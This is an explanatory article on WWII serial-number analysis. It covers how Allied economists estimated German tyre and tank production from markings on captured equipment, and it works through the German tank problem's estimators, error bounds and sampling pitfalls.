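# Estimating enemy production from serial numbers and captured equipment

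## What did the Allies need to know about German production, and how did they first estimate it?

During the Second World War the Allies estimated how many tyres, tanks, trucks and rockets Germany was making from the numbers on captured equipment. Most of this equipment carried serial numbers, which are given to items in order. In the simplest case, a gearbox numbered 500 is the 500th of its kind, so the factory has made at least 500. From early 1943 a small group of American analysts at the Embassy in London collected thousands of these numbers and used them to estimate German output. After the war the Allies obtained the German armaments ministry's statistics and could check the estimates. Statisticians call the simplest version of this exercise the German tank problem.

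Ruggles and Brodie published the main account of the work, *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, in 1947. They covered tyres first, then tanks, trucks, guns, ammunition, flying bombs and rockets. They did not cover aircraft because the British Air Ministry had kept all estimates of aircraft production for itself.

### What the figures were for

Allied planners needed to know how many weapons of each type Germany had before they could set the date of an invasion or decide what kind of war to fight after it. Just before the Normandy landings of June 1944, army intelligence was worried by rumours that Germany was producing a new tank, the Mark V or Panther, in large numbers. British and American troops had so far met only one.

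Planning bombing raids required more detailed information. The strategic bombing programme that the Allies agreed at the Casablanca Conference in January 1943 targeted particular industries and plants, and a national production total was little help in choosing between plants. According to Ruggles and Brodie, the planners of an American raid wanted to know how essential a product was, exactly where each producer was and how much it made, whether another product or factory could fill the gap, how quickly the industry would recover from bombing, and how long the product took to get from the factory to the army.

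The last item mattered for choosing bombing targets. Walt Rostow, an economist who helped choose targets for the American air forces in Europe, wrote in his memoir *Waging Economic Warfare From London* that by the end of 1942 his unit was looking for industries where destroying the fewest targets would do the most direct military harm, soonest and for longest. The Germans could reduce the harm by diverting civilian output to the army, or by using finished stocks while they repaired the plant. If three months' output of a part was in depots and on trains between the factory and the front, the factory could stand idle for about three months before the fighting units ran short. To judge a target, an analyst therefore needed to know each plant's rate of output and how much of its product was already in stock.

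Nobody had such figures. According to Rostow, the United States had committed to daylight precision bombing without first working out how to choose targets, and without the intelligence needed to choose them.

### Estimates before 1943

One way to estimate German production was to project an industry's prewar figures forward, assuming that German factories had expanded and converted to war work much as British or American factories had. The British had been making estimates of some kind since early in the war. In November 1940 Hugh Dalton, the Minister of Economic Warfare, told the House of Commons that his ministry regularly estimated Germany's economic war potential, taking into account loot and the resources of the occupied countries (Hansard, *HC Deb 12 November 1940*).

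Ruggles and Brodie objected that this approach had too many degrees of freedom, meaning quantities that the analyst could set at will. For a tyre factory, these included whether it had gone from one shift to two, how much rubber it was getting, and how much of its machinery it had switched to military tyres, which are larger and harder to make than civilian ones. If each of three such quantities is known only to within a factor of two, the answer is uncertain by a factor of eight. An analyst could narrow the range by fixing the quantities in advance, but the result would then mostly restate those assumptions. Comparison with Britain was useful for other purposes. Rostow's unit visited the nearest British equivalents of German plants to learn where a bomb would do most damage, but such visits could not show how hard the Germans were running their own plants.

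The Allies also estimated production from the German army's order of battle, a list that intelligence officers kept of its units and their locations. They multiplied the number of divisions of each kind by the standard equipment for that kind of division to work out how many tanks, guns and trucks the army should have had. Adding an allowance for losses gave a rough estimate of how many industry had delivered.

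A well-documented example of this arithmetic concerns supplies rather than production. In the winter of 1941–42, analysts at the Washington agency that soon became the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence service, tried to work out whether transport had held up the German army in Russia. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* reviewed their study some twenty years later. The analysts had very little information, so to establish German troop strength they used *New York Times* reports to piece together where each division had been on each day. They sorted the fighting into seven types, from siege to major push, and counted how many days each kind of division had spent on each. Then they multiplied those division-days by daily needs for food, fuel, ammunition and other supplies. For ammunition, they adapted the US Army's own figures for the rounds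 a weapon fires in a day of active combat.

The reviewers compared the results with the diary of Franz Halder, the chief of the German army's General Staff, and the comparison is painful:

| Quantity, 1941 | Washington estimate | Halder's diary or other German figures |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions at the start | 195 | 141 |
| Tanks per panzer (armoured) division | 430 | 210 |
| Cars and trucks at the start | 374,000 | 500,000 |
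| Ammunition used per day, August | about 66,000 tons | about 8,200 tons |
| Supply trains per day to the main bases | 275 | 59 (September) |

Some of the errors were underestimates, as the line for cars and trucks shows, but the overestimates were larger and the multiplication compounded them. CIA reviewers put the errors in the aggregate figures at 400 to 500 per cent. They thought the largest source of error in the supply requirements was probably the unstated assumption that the Germans replaced men and equipment as they lost them. In September 1941 Halder noted that tanks were down by 40 per cent, when the estimate allowed for attrition of 2.5 per cent. The study still reached the roughly correct conclusion that the Germans had suffered local and temporary supply shortages but no general one. It did so because the analysts had overestimated the army's needs and the railways' capacity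 by similar amounts.

The same assumption is a bigger problem when estimating production. An analyst who works out what industry must have made from what an army is supposed to have will always conclude that industry made enough. If German factories were falling short and panzer divisions were going into battle at half strength, the analyst could not detect it with this method.

The remaining sources were secret agents and prisoner interrogations, which produced plenty of material on individual plants. Ruggles and Brodie suppose that some of these reports were accurate, but analysts could not tell which, and could find a report to support almost any rate of output for a given plant. They therefore chose what seemed reasonable, which depended on what people in London and Washington already believed about Germany. Such reports could also miss major developments altogether. According to The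 Tank Museum's *When did British Intelligence learn about The Tiger?*, British intelligence suspected for years that Germany was developing a heavy tank, but did not learn of the Tiger until months after the Germans had sent it into action in September 1942.

Ruggles and Brodie were arguing for a rival technique, and they probably make the alternatives sound a little worse than they were. Allied intelligence did have some good sources. Rostow recalls watching German fighter factories grow in reconnaissance photographs during 1943, and says that decrypted German messages promptly proved in 1944 that attacks on oil plants were doing damage. But a photograph of a factory doesn't show how much it produces, and intercepted messages covered only what their senders happened to be discussing. The complaint seems fair for routine counts of each manufacturer's tyres or trucks. Many national estimates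 turned out to be wrong even in their order of magnitude.

### The people in London

The Economic Warfare Division of the American Embassy, which took up the problem, also had other duties. It was set up in March 1942 to bring British and American economic warfare closer together. Britain had put all this work under one Ministry of Economic Warfare on the day it declared war, whereas in Washington it was scattered over many agencies. *Holocaust-Era Assets*, the National Archives' guide to the Embassy's records, describes how the division sat with the British on the committee running the blockade of Germany, helped to plan trade agreements with neutral countries, and monitored the buying-up of goods in Spain, Portugal and Turkey before Germany could get them. Ruggles and Brodie call it a centralised intelligence agency, but intelligence was only part of its work.

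Its head from 1942 to 1944 was Winfield Riefler, who came from the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dodis, the database of Swiss diplomatic documents, lists him as a minister at the Embassy. The Board of Economic Warfare (1942), one of the Washington agencies, sent the tickets on 7 March 1942 for a journey through New York and Lisbon. His analysts were on loan from the OSS, the State Department and the Foreign Economic Administration, which had absorbed the Board's work by the end of 1943. The loan seems to have gone smoothly. When Riefler asked to go home in June 1944, the head of the Foreign Economic Administration, Crowley (1944), replied that the London office caused less concern than the rest of the organisation.

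Rostow's group, the Enemy Objectives Unit, formally belonged to the same division. It had 15 professional staff over its 32 months, all but two of them from the OSS, and it admitted almost no one except the ambassador and a few air force officers. Rostow's recollections do not mention serial numbers, and Ruggles and Brodie do not mention the unit, so the people who chose the targets may have worked largely separately from those who counted the tyres. They still had a common interest, because one of the main uses of the counts was to judge whether an industry was worth bombing.

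British experts on the German rubber industry had already collected markings from about 2,000 tyres, some from German aircraft that had come down in Britain and some from supply dumps in North Africa. They used the markings mainly to find out which firms made tyres for the German forces. They had also begun to look into whether the numbers could yield production figures, but they were short of staff and had more urgent work. By agreement, a few American analysts took over the sample.

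It is harder to establish which Americans did what. Richard Ruggles was in his twenties and had just finished a doctorate in economics at Harvard when he joined the OSS. SNAC's *Ruggles, Richard, 1916-2001*, an archival directory entry, says he analysed the serial numbers of tanks and tyres. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Nancy and Richard Ruggles* (2021) credits him with working out how to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. Ruggles's own article, however, names no inventor and describes the technique as developing informally out of contacts between the Embassy and the British ministry. His co-author, Henry Brodie, was at the State Department by 1947, and the article does not divide the credit between them.

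*The Contribution of Economists to Military Intelligence During World War II* (Guglielmo 2008) cites a letter of 26 May 1945 by another economist, Sidney Alexander, titled "Story of the Serial Numbers Analysis". Alexander, who was later at the International Monetary Fund and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, presumably had some part in the work or knew it closely. The paper also lists an American intelligence study called "Captured German Tires", dated 9 December 1942, a few weeks before the analysis in London began, according to Ruggles and Brodie. It therefore seems unlikely that one young economist solved the problem alone.

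### Why the makers numbered their products

A marking is any identifying sign on a product or one of its parts. German equipment carried many markings, some stamped or moulded into the item and some on an attached nameplate. A complete set gave the maker's name and location, the date of manufacture and a serial number. It might also include a trademark, the number of the mould or casting that shaped the part, and the stamp of the army inspector who accepted it. Many items had only some of these markings.

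Ruggles and Brodie give two practical reasons why the makers labelled their products so thoroughly. If a part failed in the field, the army could trace it to the factory that had made it and have the fault corrected. Repair depots also needed to order spares that fitted. German tank designs changed constantly, so the army's spare-parts books identified each model by its range of chassis numbers, and a mechanic could use the number on a damaged tank to look up which version of a part to ask for. Tyre makers also had a commercial reason to put the date in a two-letter code, which let them and their dealers tell how old a tyre was without revealing its age to customers.

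These markings are valuable as evidence in large part because they were not meant for the enemy. An agent may invent a figure and a prisoner may repeat a rumour, but a factory that misnumbered its products would have confused its own army's mechanics. The Germans did see some of the danger, and after 1940 they replaced the names of tank makers with three-letter codes, but they kept numbering the tanks.

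The older evidence, prewar capacity and tables of equipment, indicated what a factory could make and what an army should have. Serial numbers come from production itself, and if the maker numbers in order and skips nothing, they give a running count of output. Some other numbers on a machine do not count output. A mould number, for example, identifies the mould, so a thousand tyres may bear the same one.

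In statistics, the population is the complete set of items an analyst wants to count, and the sample is the part the analyst has information about. If Germany made 3,000 gearboxes of one pattern and Allied officers copied down the serial numbers of 40, the population is the 3,000 gearboxes and the sample is the 40. An item can be in the sample even if nobody on the Allied side saw it, because a captured logbook or repair record can also supply its number.

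The analysts in London could not choose their sample, which came from wherever a German aircraft had crashed or a German unit had abandoned its stores. Before they could generalise from it, they had to decide whether tyres from Kent and Libya were representative of all the tyres Germany was making.

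## How can a total be estimated from a few serial numbers?

Suppose a factory has made N tanks and numbered them 1, 2, 3 and so on, without gaps. The enemy captures k of them and reads their serial numbers. The simplest assumption is uniform sampling, meaning that every tank is equally likely to be among those captured. The German tank problem is to estimate N from the k serial numbers.

Suppose four captured tanks carry the serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. The highest number, the sample maximum m, is 60, so the factory has made at least 60 tanks. As an estimate of the total, m is usually too low, because it is right only if the last tank made is one of the four captured. If the factory has made 74 tanks, for example, the chance of that is 4 in 74, or about 1 in 18. The estimate should therefore be m plus some amount.

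Mathematicians encountered this problem long before tanks existed. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes, 2025) cites a history that traces it back to Laplace and the American philosopher C. S. Peirce. According to *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023), Alan Turing and Andrew Gleason discussed a version of it in a Washington restaurant in 1942, asking how best to estimate the number of taxicabs in a town from the licence numbers of a few.

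### Two ways to derive the estimate

The quickest derivation uses the gaps. There are 18 unseen numbers below 19, another 20 between 19 and 40, one between 40 and 42, and 17 between 42 and 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, an average of 14 per gap. A fifth gap runs from 61 to N. Under uniform sampling, all five gaps have the same expected size, so 14 is a sensible guess for the fifth, and the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74.

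France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, who uses the same arithmetic to tell a scent-tracking robot when it has reached the source of a smell, gives the general form. With k numbers there are m − k unseen numbers below m, spread over k gaps, so

estimate of N = m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

The wartime analysts reasoned this way. Ruggles and Brodie report that about 20 mould numbers on one firm's rubber tyres for tank wheels had a maximum of 77 and an average gap of about 3, which gave an estimate of about 80 moulds. The formula gives 79.85.

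The second derivation takes longer but shows in what sense the answer is right. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways of choosing k things from n. There are C(N, k) possible samples, all equally likely. For the highest number to be exactly m, the sample must contain m and k − 1 of the m − 1 numbers below it. The probability of a sample maximum of m is therefore

C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k).

To find the average sample maximum, Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, multiply each possible m by this probability and add up. Two facts make the sum collapse. First, m × C(m − 1, k − 1) equals k × C(m, k). Second, adding C(m, k) over every m from k to N gives C(N + 1, k + 1). To see why, count the ways of choosing k + 1 numbers from 1 to N + 1, sorted by the largest one chosen: if the largest is m + 1, the other k come from the numbers 1 to m. What remains is

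average sample maximum = k(N + 1)/(k + 1).

If a factory has made N tanks, numbered from 1, and the enemy captures k of them at random, the highest captured serial number, m, averages k(N + 1)/(k + 1). With 74 tanks made and four captured, that average is 4 × 75/5 = 60. Replacing the average with the observed m and solving for N gives the estimate m(1 + 1/k) − 1. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would average N over many repetitions of the capture. With one captured tank, it is 2m − 1, which amounts to guessing that the tank came from the middle of the series. If the enemy captures every tank, the estimate is exactly N.

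### Why the other numbers don't help

Once an analyst knows that four tanks were captured and that the highest number was 60, the lower numbers, 19, 40 and 42, give no further information about N. The first derivation used them only to calculate the average gap, which depends only on m and k. For any N of 60 or more, the probability of capturing exactly these four tanks is 1/C(N, 4), the same as for tanks 1, 2, 3 and 60, or 57, 58, 59 and 60. *The Distribution of Order Statistics Under Sampling Without Replacement* (O'Neill, 2022) gives the formal proof. The lower numbers are still useful for checking whether the sampling was uniform.

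The same expression shows why maximum likelihood, a standard statistical method, fails here. The method chooses the value of N that makes the observed sample most probable. Since 1/C(N, 4) gets smaller as N grows, it always chooses the smallest possible N, in this case 60.

Only one correction to m removes the bias. Caminati (2023) outlines the argument in *Serial number analysis*. If the factory has made only four tanks and the enemy has captured all four, m must be 4, so an unbiased rule must give an estimate of 4 when m is 4. If the factory has made five tanks and the enemy has captured four, m is 4 one time in five and 5 the other four times. For the estimates to average 5, the rule must give 5.25 when m is 5. Repeating this calculation for each larger total fixes the estimate for every m, and the result always agrees with the formula. Because m also contains all the sample's information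 about N, no other unbiased estimate has a smaller variance.

Many other estimators are possible, but all of them are worse. Doubling the average of the four numbers and subtracting one gives 79.5, which looks reasonable, but the same rule applied to 5, 6, 7 and 60 gives 38, even though tank 60 has been captured. In *Generalizing the German Tank Problem*, Lee and Miller (2022) tried scaling up the second-highest number, and then weighted mixtures of the highest and lower numbers. Neither did better than using m alone. In the running example, the second-highest number gives an estimate of 69, with a variance more than two and a half times that of the estimate from m.

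The statistician R. C. Geary suggested a different estimate, 2^(1/k) × m, which is too high about as often as it is too low. Here it comes to about 71. The unbiased estimate is too high slightly more often than not, but its errors average out to zero because it misses by more when it is too low.

### How large is the error?

The variance, which is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, is

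(N + 1)(N − k) / (k(k + 2)).

With N = 74 and k = 4, the variance is about 219, so the standard deviation is about 15 tanks, or 20 per cent of the total. The true N is unknown in practice, so an analyst must use the estimate instead.

Since the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60 prove that N is at least 60, the interesting question is how much larger it could be. If the factory had made 127 tanks, each captured tank would have a 60 in 127 chance of being numbered 60 or lower, and the chance of all four being so is (60/127)⁴, or about 5 per cent. Any larger total would make the sample even more surprising. A one-sided 95 per cent interval therefore runs from 60 to about 127. The upper limit in general is m × 20^(1/k). (An exact count, which allows for the fact that nobody captures the same tank twice, brings 127 down to 125.)

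Ruggles and Brodie put the chance that they had not underestimated the number of moulds by more than 10 per cent at 13 in 14. The same reasoning gives their figure, since if there had been 88 moulds, the chance of 20 random numbers all being 77 or lower would be (77/88)²⁰, or about 1 in 14.

Four tanks leave a wide range, but it narrows quickly:

| Tanks captured (k) | Estimate | Standard deviation, as share of N | Upper 95% limit |
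|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2m − 1 | 58% | 20m |
| 2 | 1.5m − 1 | 35% | 4.5m |
| 4 | 1.25m − 1 | 20% | 2.1m |
| 10 | 1.1m − 1 | 9% | 1.35m |
| 20 | 1.05m − 1 | 5% | 1.16m |
| 100 | 1.01m − 1 | 1% | 1.03m |

The percentages hold when N is much larger than k. Doubling the sample roughly halves the error of the rule based on m. In most statistical work, such as opinion polling, the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as much data. With a sample of 100 tanks, the rule of doubling the average would be off by nearly 6 per cent, against 1 per cent for the rule based on m.

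Because serial numbers run in order, twenty of them give an error of about 5 per cent whether the factory has made a thousand items or a million. Chatterjee and colleagues compare this with the case where each item has a unique mark but the marks follow no order. An observer then cannot estimate the total until the same item turns up twice, and the number of sightings this takes grows roughly with the square root of the total. For 10,000 items it typically takes about 125 sightings, and the first repeat gives only a crude estimate.

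### The Bayesian version

An analyst may prefer a probability for each possible total, because "There is a 10 per cent chance that they have more than 127 tanks" is more useful to a planner than a statement about how often a procedure works. Bayesian statistics supplies such probabilities but requires a prior, which is a set of probabilities for N chosen before seeing any serial numbers. Multiplying each prior probability by the probability of the observed sample given that N, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after seeing the numbers.

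Suppose the prior is flat, so that every total up to some very high limit is equally probable. The posterior for the four tanks is then zero below 60, highest at 60, and falls steadily from there. The probability that N exceeds some number n is

C(m − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k − 1),

which for n = 74 is just over a half and for n = 75 just under. The median is therefore about 74.5. The mean is (m − 1)(k − 1)/(k − 2), or 88.5.

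The mean is 14 tanks higher than the median because the distribution is lopsided. The total cannot be below 60, but it could be 150 or 300, and there is about a 6 per cent chance that it is above 150. If all the possible totals above 150 were replaced by 151, the median would stay the same but the mean would fall, because the mean depends on how large those totals are. The median is usually the better single figure to report.

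The Bayesian median is close to the earlier estimate of 74 partly by luck. With two tanks and a highest number of 60, the unbiased estimate is 89 and the Bayesian median is about 118. For the original sample, the flat prior leaves about a 10 per cent chance of more than 127 tanks, where the earlier calculation used 5 per cent. A flat prior treats a total between 1,000 and 1,100 as just as likely as one between 60 and 160, which is a strong assumption about a tank factory. If the prior probability instead halves each time the total doubles, the chance of more than 127 tanks falls to about 5 per cent.

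With very small samples, the estimate can depend almost entirely on the prior. If the sample is a single tank, number 60, a flat prior makes the posterior probability of each total N proportional to 1/N. The sum of 1/N grows without end, so there is no estimate without an upper limit on N. The median is about 240 if the limit is 1,000 tanks and about 770 if it is 10,000. The serial number does little more than rule out totals below 60. With two tanks, the higher numbered 60, the median settles near 118 as the limit rises, but the mean keeps growing, from about 178 with a limit of 1,000 to 305 with a limit of 10,000. The mean settles only with at least three tanks, and the standard deviation only with at least four. With four tanks, the standard deviation in the running example is still about 50.

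A realistic limit can help. Simon works through a case with three captured tanks, numbered 3, 14 and 15, and a prior upper limit of 35 on the total. The median is 19, and the most probable totals, which together hold at least 80 per cent of the probability, run from 15 to 25. Raising the limit to 70 moves the median only to 20 and the top of the range to 29. After nine more captures, the range narrows to 19 and 20. Simon had generated the serial numbers from a true total of 20.

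### When the first number is unknown

A factory may not start its numbering at 1. It may continue the numbering of an earlier model or begin a new series at, say, 20,001. In that case m mostly reflects where the series began, so the estimate has to use the spread s between the highest and lowest numbers seen.

The gap argument still works. In the running example the spread is 60 − 19 = 41. Between 19 and 60 there are three gaps with 38 unseen numbers in them, or about 12.7 each. There is now an unknown stretch at both ends, so the estimate is the 42 numbers from 19 to 60 plus two average gaps, which comes to about 67. In general,

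estimate of N = s(k + 1)/(k − 1) − 1.

The estimate is less precise when the starting serial number is unknown. If the true total is 74, the standard deviation with four tanks rises from about 15 to about 24. A single tank gives no estimate, because there is no spread between serial numbers to measure.

Clark and colleagues derived this formula in 2021 and wrote that they had not found it in print elsewhere, but the American statistician Leo Goodman had published it nearly seventy years earlier. He took up the problem after reading Ruggles and Brodie's account and set out the theory in his 1952 paper, *Serial Number Analysis*. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of him (2024), the paper gave the unbiased estimates with the smallest variance, both when the first serial number is known and when it is not, and a way to estimate that variance.

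Goodman's second paper, in 1954, applied the theory to office furniture. He collected the serial numbers of 31 desks, bookcases and other items in the Division of Social Sciences at the University of Chicago. The lowest was 83 and the highest was 2,787, a spread of 2,704, which gives an estimate of about 2,883 (Goodman left out the final −1 and got 2,884). According to Caminati, a secretary found the official record after days of searching, and the true figure was 2,885.

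An error of one or two was luck, because with 31 numbers and a total of 2,885, the formula has a standard deviation of about 130. Stratigery's blog post *Practical Techniques in Serial Number Analysis* reran the exercise 30 times with random numbers and got estimates from 2,459 to 3,044.

### From totals to monthly output

An analyst needs estimated totals at two dates to work out the monthly output that the bombing planners wanted. Suppose the four tanks above were all made by the end of March, so the estimated total at that date is 74. A separate sample of nine tanks made by the end of June has a highest serial number of 180, which gives an estimate of 180 × 10/9 − 1 = 199. The factory therefore made about 125 tanks in those three months, or about 42 a month.

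The monthly rate is uncertain because both totals contain errors. Their standard deviations are about 15 and 20 tanks, which combine to about 25, so the estimate is 42 tanks a month, give or take 8. If the two dates were only a month apart, the same error would be about 25 tanks a month, more than half the estimate. The analyst does not need to know the first serial number in the series, because both totals are counted from it and it cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

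Dates on the items make this much easier. If the highest number on a tyre with a January code is 5,120 and the lowest with a February code is 5,180, January's production ended between the two. Subtracting this boundary from the one between February and March gives February's output. The London analysts got monthly figures for five tyre makers from about 1,400 dated tyres, or only about five tyres per maker per month.

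### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula works only if the serial numbers are consecutive. If a maker skips some, the estimate includes tanks that do not exist. For example, a factory that uses only the first 60 numbers in every hundred will appear to have made two-thirds more tanks than it has. German tank makers left blocks of chassis numbers partly unused. An analyst can allow for known gaps, but not for unknown ones. The series also has to start at 1; otherwise, the analyst has to use the spread of the observed numbers.

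Uniform sampling is the harder condition to meet. O'Neill calls it tenuous for tanks captured in war, which turn up a few at a time. Meanwhile, the factory keeps producing tanks, and the newest have had the least time to reach the front and be captured.

Suppose a factory has made 1,000 tanks, and each of the latest 250 is only a fifth as likely to be captured as an older one. With four captured tanks, the estimate averages about 830. With 20, it averages about 890, which is closer but still 11 per cent too low, and the analyst now expects an error of only 5 per cent. The supposed 95 per cent interval contains the true total only about half the time. If the latest 250 have not left Germany, capturing more tanks does not help. The estimate stays at about 750, the number of tanks that have reached the front, and with 100 captured tanks the interval typically runs from about 744 to 766.

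The opposite bias does less harm. Simon imagines older tanks fighting on fronts where captures are difficult, which would leave too many new ones in the sample. This raises m towards N, but m cannot exceed N if the numbering is consecutive, so the estimate can be at most 1/k too high, or 5 per cent with 20 tanks. An underestimate has no such limit.

Goodman's 1954 paper includes a test for uneven sampling. For each serial number, the test compares the share of the sample below it with the share expected if the numbers were spread evenly between the lowest and highest, then takes the largest difference. In the paper's furniture example, only four of the 29 pieces between the two extremes, or 14 per cent, had numbers below 895, where an even spread would have put 30 per cent. Uniform sampling produces a difference at least as large as these 16 percentage points more than 30 per cent of the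 time. Goodman's example of a cut-off for rejecting uniform sampling was higher, at 8/29, or about 28 points.

The test often misses uneven sampling. Stratigery, whose author disclaims any expertise in statistics, simulated 100 samples of 31 numbers heavily concentrated at the low end of a series of 2,885. The estimates averaged about 1,530, barely half the true total, but only 33 of the 100 samples failed the test. The test also cannot detect the missing 250 tanks, because it checks for unevenness only between the lowest and highest numbers observed. If every tank up to number 750 is equally likely to be captured and no tank above 750 can be, the sample will look uniform. An analyst needs other evidence of the missing tanks, such as the dates on captured ones, which show how old tanks usually are when they reach the front.

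## How did the analysts turn markings into production figures?

### Reading the dates on tyres

The 2,000 tyres in the British sample carried the maker's name in plain lettering, a serial number, and a two-letter code for the date of manufacture. When the American analysts sorted each maker's tyres by serial number, they saw that the firms numbered their tyres systematically. But they could not yet tell how many tyres a firm had made in a given month, because they had not deciphered the date codes.

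Ruggles and Brodie explain that the analysts broke the codes by assuming that one letter stood for the month and the other for the year. A month letter should take 12 different values and a year letter probably three to six, so the position with more variety was the month. The serial numbers then put the months in order. For example, if all of one maker's tyres with the same year letter are sorted from the lowest serial number to the highest, and their month letters run F, F, U, L, L, L, D, A, then F is January, U is February, L is March, and so on.

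This works only with tyres from nearly every month. Where the sample was too thin, the analysts looked for words. The codes only had to puzzle customers, and several firms had simply picked a phrase with 12 letters:

| Maker | Month letters, January to December | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Fulda | F U L D A M U N S T E R | The firm's name and Münster |
| Phoenix | F O N I X H A M B U R G | The firm's name, respelt, and Hamburg |
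| Dunlop | T I E B R A P O L N U D | "Dunlop Arbeit" (*Arbeit* means work) backwards |
| Semperit | A B C D E F G H I J K L | The alphabet |

Fulda's phrase contains U twice, so a Fulda tyre marked U could date from February or July, and only its serial number shows which.

The code used by Continental, the largest maker, was harder to work out. The months were represented by the letters of Braunschweig, the city where, according to Ruggles and Brodie, the firm had its central offices. But when the analysts sorted the tyres by serial number, the letters came out in a scrambled order. The code may have been an anagram of the city's name, though that seemed too obscure for a code meant to be read without a code book. Alternatively, the months may have followed the spelling of the name, forwards or backwards, and Continental may have given each month its own band of serial numbers without putting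 the bands in date order.

The analysts could settle the matter by comparing the gaps between serial numbers. A firm that reserves a band of numbers for February has to do so before it knows how many tyres it will make that month, so some numbers will go unused. The gap between the last observed tyre of one month and the first of the next should then be larger and more irregular than the gaps between neighbouring tyres within a month. If Continental numbered its tyres as it made them, all the gaps should be alike. After waiting for more tyres, the analysts found that the standard deviation of the gaps between months was no larger than that of the gaps within them. Continental had therefore used one continuous series, and the code was indeed an anagram.

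How the analysts decoded the year letters varied from maker to maker. Some tyre sizes, especially for aircraft, were new types that the analysts could date. Other tyres seemed to be the original equipment of a vehicle or aircraft that carried a date. At some firms the year 1939 stood out because output fell sharply as they converted to military tyres. Once the analysts had reliable dates for one firm, they could often work out a second firm's year letters from how the second firm's tyres were spread over the years.

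### From dates to output

Once they could date the tyres, the analysts estimated the output of five firms for nearly every month from 1939 to mid-1943. Together, these firms made over 70 per cent of German tyres.

A rough calculation shows how precise the results could be. The analysts put total output in early 1943 at about 175,000 tyres a month, so each of the five firms made something like 25,000. With about five tyres per firm per month, neighbouring tyres in the sample were about 5,000 numbers apart. An analyst who places the end of a month halfway between two such tyres will typically get that month's output wrong by about a fifth. But a tyre wrongly counted in January is missing from February, so the errors largely cancel, and over a whole year the error is less than 2 per cent. (On the same figures, 2,000 tyres were about a fiftieth of 1 per cent of German production over the period,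 and not three-tenths of 1 per cent, as Ruggles and Brodie write.)

Six smaller firms made the rest. For two of them, the analysts could estimate output in scattered months of 1941 and 1942. For the other four, which made about 20 per cent of all tyres, they had only each firm's share of the sample, so they assumed that a firm with 5 per cent of the sampled tyres made about 5 per cent of the total. That is reasonable only if the tyres from Kent and Libya were representative of all German tyres.

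Aircraft tyres were overrepresented in the sample because so many German aircraft had come down in Britain. They supplied almost 60 per cent of the markings but made up only about 15 per cent of production, so an aircraft tyre was about eight times as likely as a vehicle tyre to end up in the sample. Since only three firms made aircraft tyres, the analysts could treat the two groups separately. Each major firm's share of the sample then matched the share of output that its serial numbers implied. This is good evidence that the sample was otherwise representative, because the number of a firm's tyres the Allies found does not depend on how high their serial numbers run. The sample also included tyres from every known German plant. Ruggles and Brodie add that many German units had gone to Africa from Russia and taken their equipment with them, so tyres from Libya could represent more than one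 front.

The analysts also recalculated output for well-covered months from a random subset of the tyres and got much the same figures. This is weaker evidence, because any bias in the full sample would also be in the subset.

The analysts issued their first tyre report in October 1943. By July 1944 collectors had supplied more than 11,000 markings, enough for monthly estimates covering 98 per cent of the industry. The Allies bombed one of the plants while the first report was being prepared, and the analysts used the tyre markings to work out its monthly output before and after the raid, the kind of figure the bombing planners had lacked.

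### Mould numbers and capacity

Tyre makers also numbered their moulds, usually from 1 and with a separate series for each tyre size. They cut the number into the inside of the mould, so it stood out in raised figures on every tyre made in it. To estimate how many moulds a firm had for each size, the analysts took the highest mould number in their sample and added the average gap between the numbers. British manufacturers told them how many tyres one mould could make in a day, and the analysts multiplied the two figures to get the plant's daily capacity.

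A firm's capacity can exceed its output, because a firm short of rubber may leave moulds idle, but the two figures were useful together. Output by tyre size showed how much rubber Germany was consuming. Another marking gave the percentage of natural rubber in the tyre, which showed the analysts how Germany was using its stocks of crude rubber. The people estimating aircraft production also used the aircraft tyre estimates as a check.

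### Tank numbers and their gaps

The analysts next collected about 1,200 chassis numbers of German tanks, mostly from captured papers rather than from the tanks themselves. Log books found in North Africa gave a tank's chassis and engine numbers, its date of manufacture, and the name or code of its assembler. Divisional headquarters left behind lists of their tanks, and repair depots had recorded the numbers of every tank they worked on. These papers made the sample less dependent on which tanks the Germans lost on a particular battlefield.

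Tanks were numbered differently from tyres. All makers of a given type of tank shared one series of numbers. Mark I tanks had numbers up to 20,000, Mark IIs from 20,000 to 30,000, and so on. Within each series, some central authority had allotted every maker one or more bands of numbers, not necessarily all of which were used.

The Panther shows how misleading the raw numbers could be. According to the enthusiast's compilation *Panther production volumes and chassis numbers (Fgst.Nr.)*, four firms began building it in early 1943, each with its own band of chassis numbers, starting at 210001, 211001, 212001 and 213001. By the time they finished the first model in September, the highest number was 213220. An analyst who assumed the numbers ran unbroken from 210001 would have counted 3,220 tanks, when the firms had made 842.

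The bands also contained smaller gaps. When the analysts divided the bands into blocks of 100, they noticed that two models of the same tank never shared a block. This kept the ranges in the army's spare-parts books to round numbers. If a maker changed models after the 40th tank in a block, for example, it left the other 60 numbers unused and started the new model at the next hundred. These gaps were common, and the Allies had no list of them.

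The analysts found that they could measure the gaps from the sample itself. If makers had filled every block, the last two digits of the observed numbers would be spread evenly. If they often stopped partway, low endings would be more common, as indeed they were:

| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26–50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
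| 51–75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76–100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |
| *Implied share of numbers used* | *68%* | *60%* | *83%* | *86%* |

The first four rows come from Ruggles and Brodie. They call the remaining calculation relatively simple but do not print it, so the last row is a reconstruction. It assumes that makers used every number in the first quarter of each block. For the Mark II, that quarter has 42 per cent of the sample, which then corresponds to 25 tanks per block. The next quarter has 33 per cent, which corresponds to 25 × 33/42, or about 20 tanks. The last two quarters come to about 9 and 6. The total is about 60 tanks for every 100 numbers, so if 20 blocks of Mark II numbers were in use, the estimate would be about 1,200 tanks instead of 2,000.

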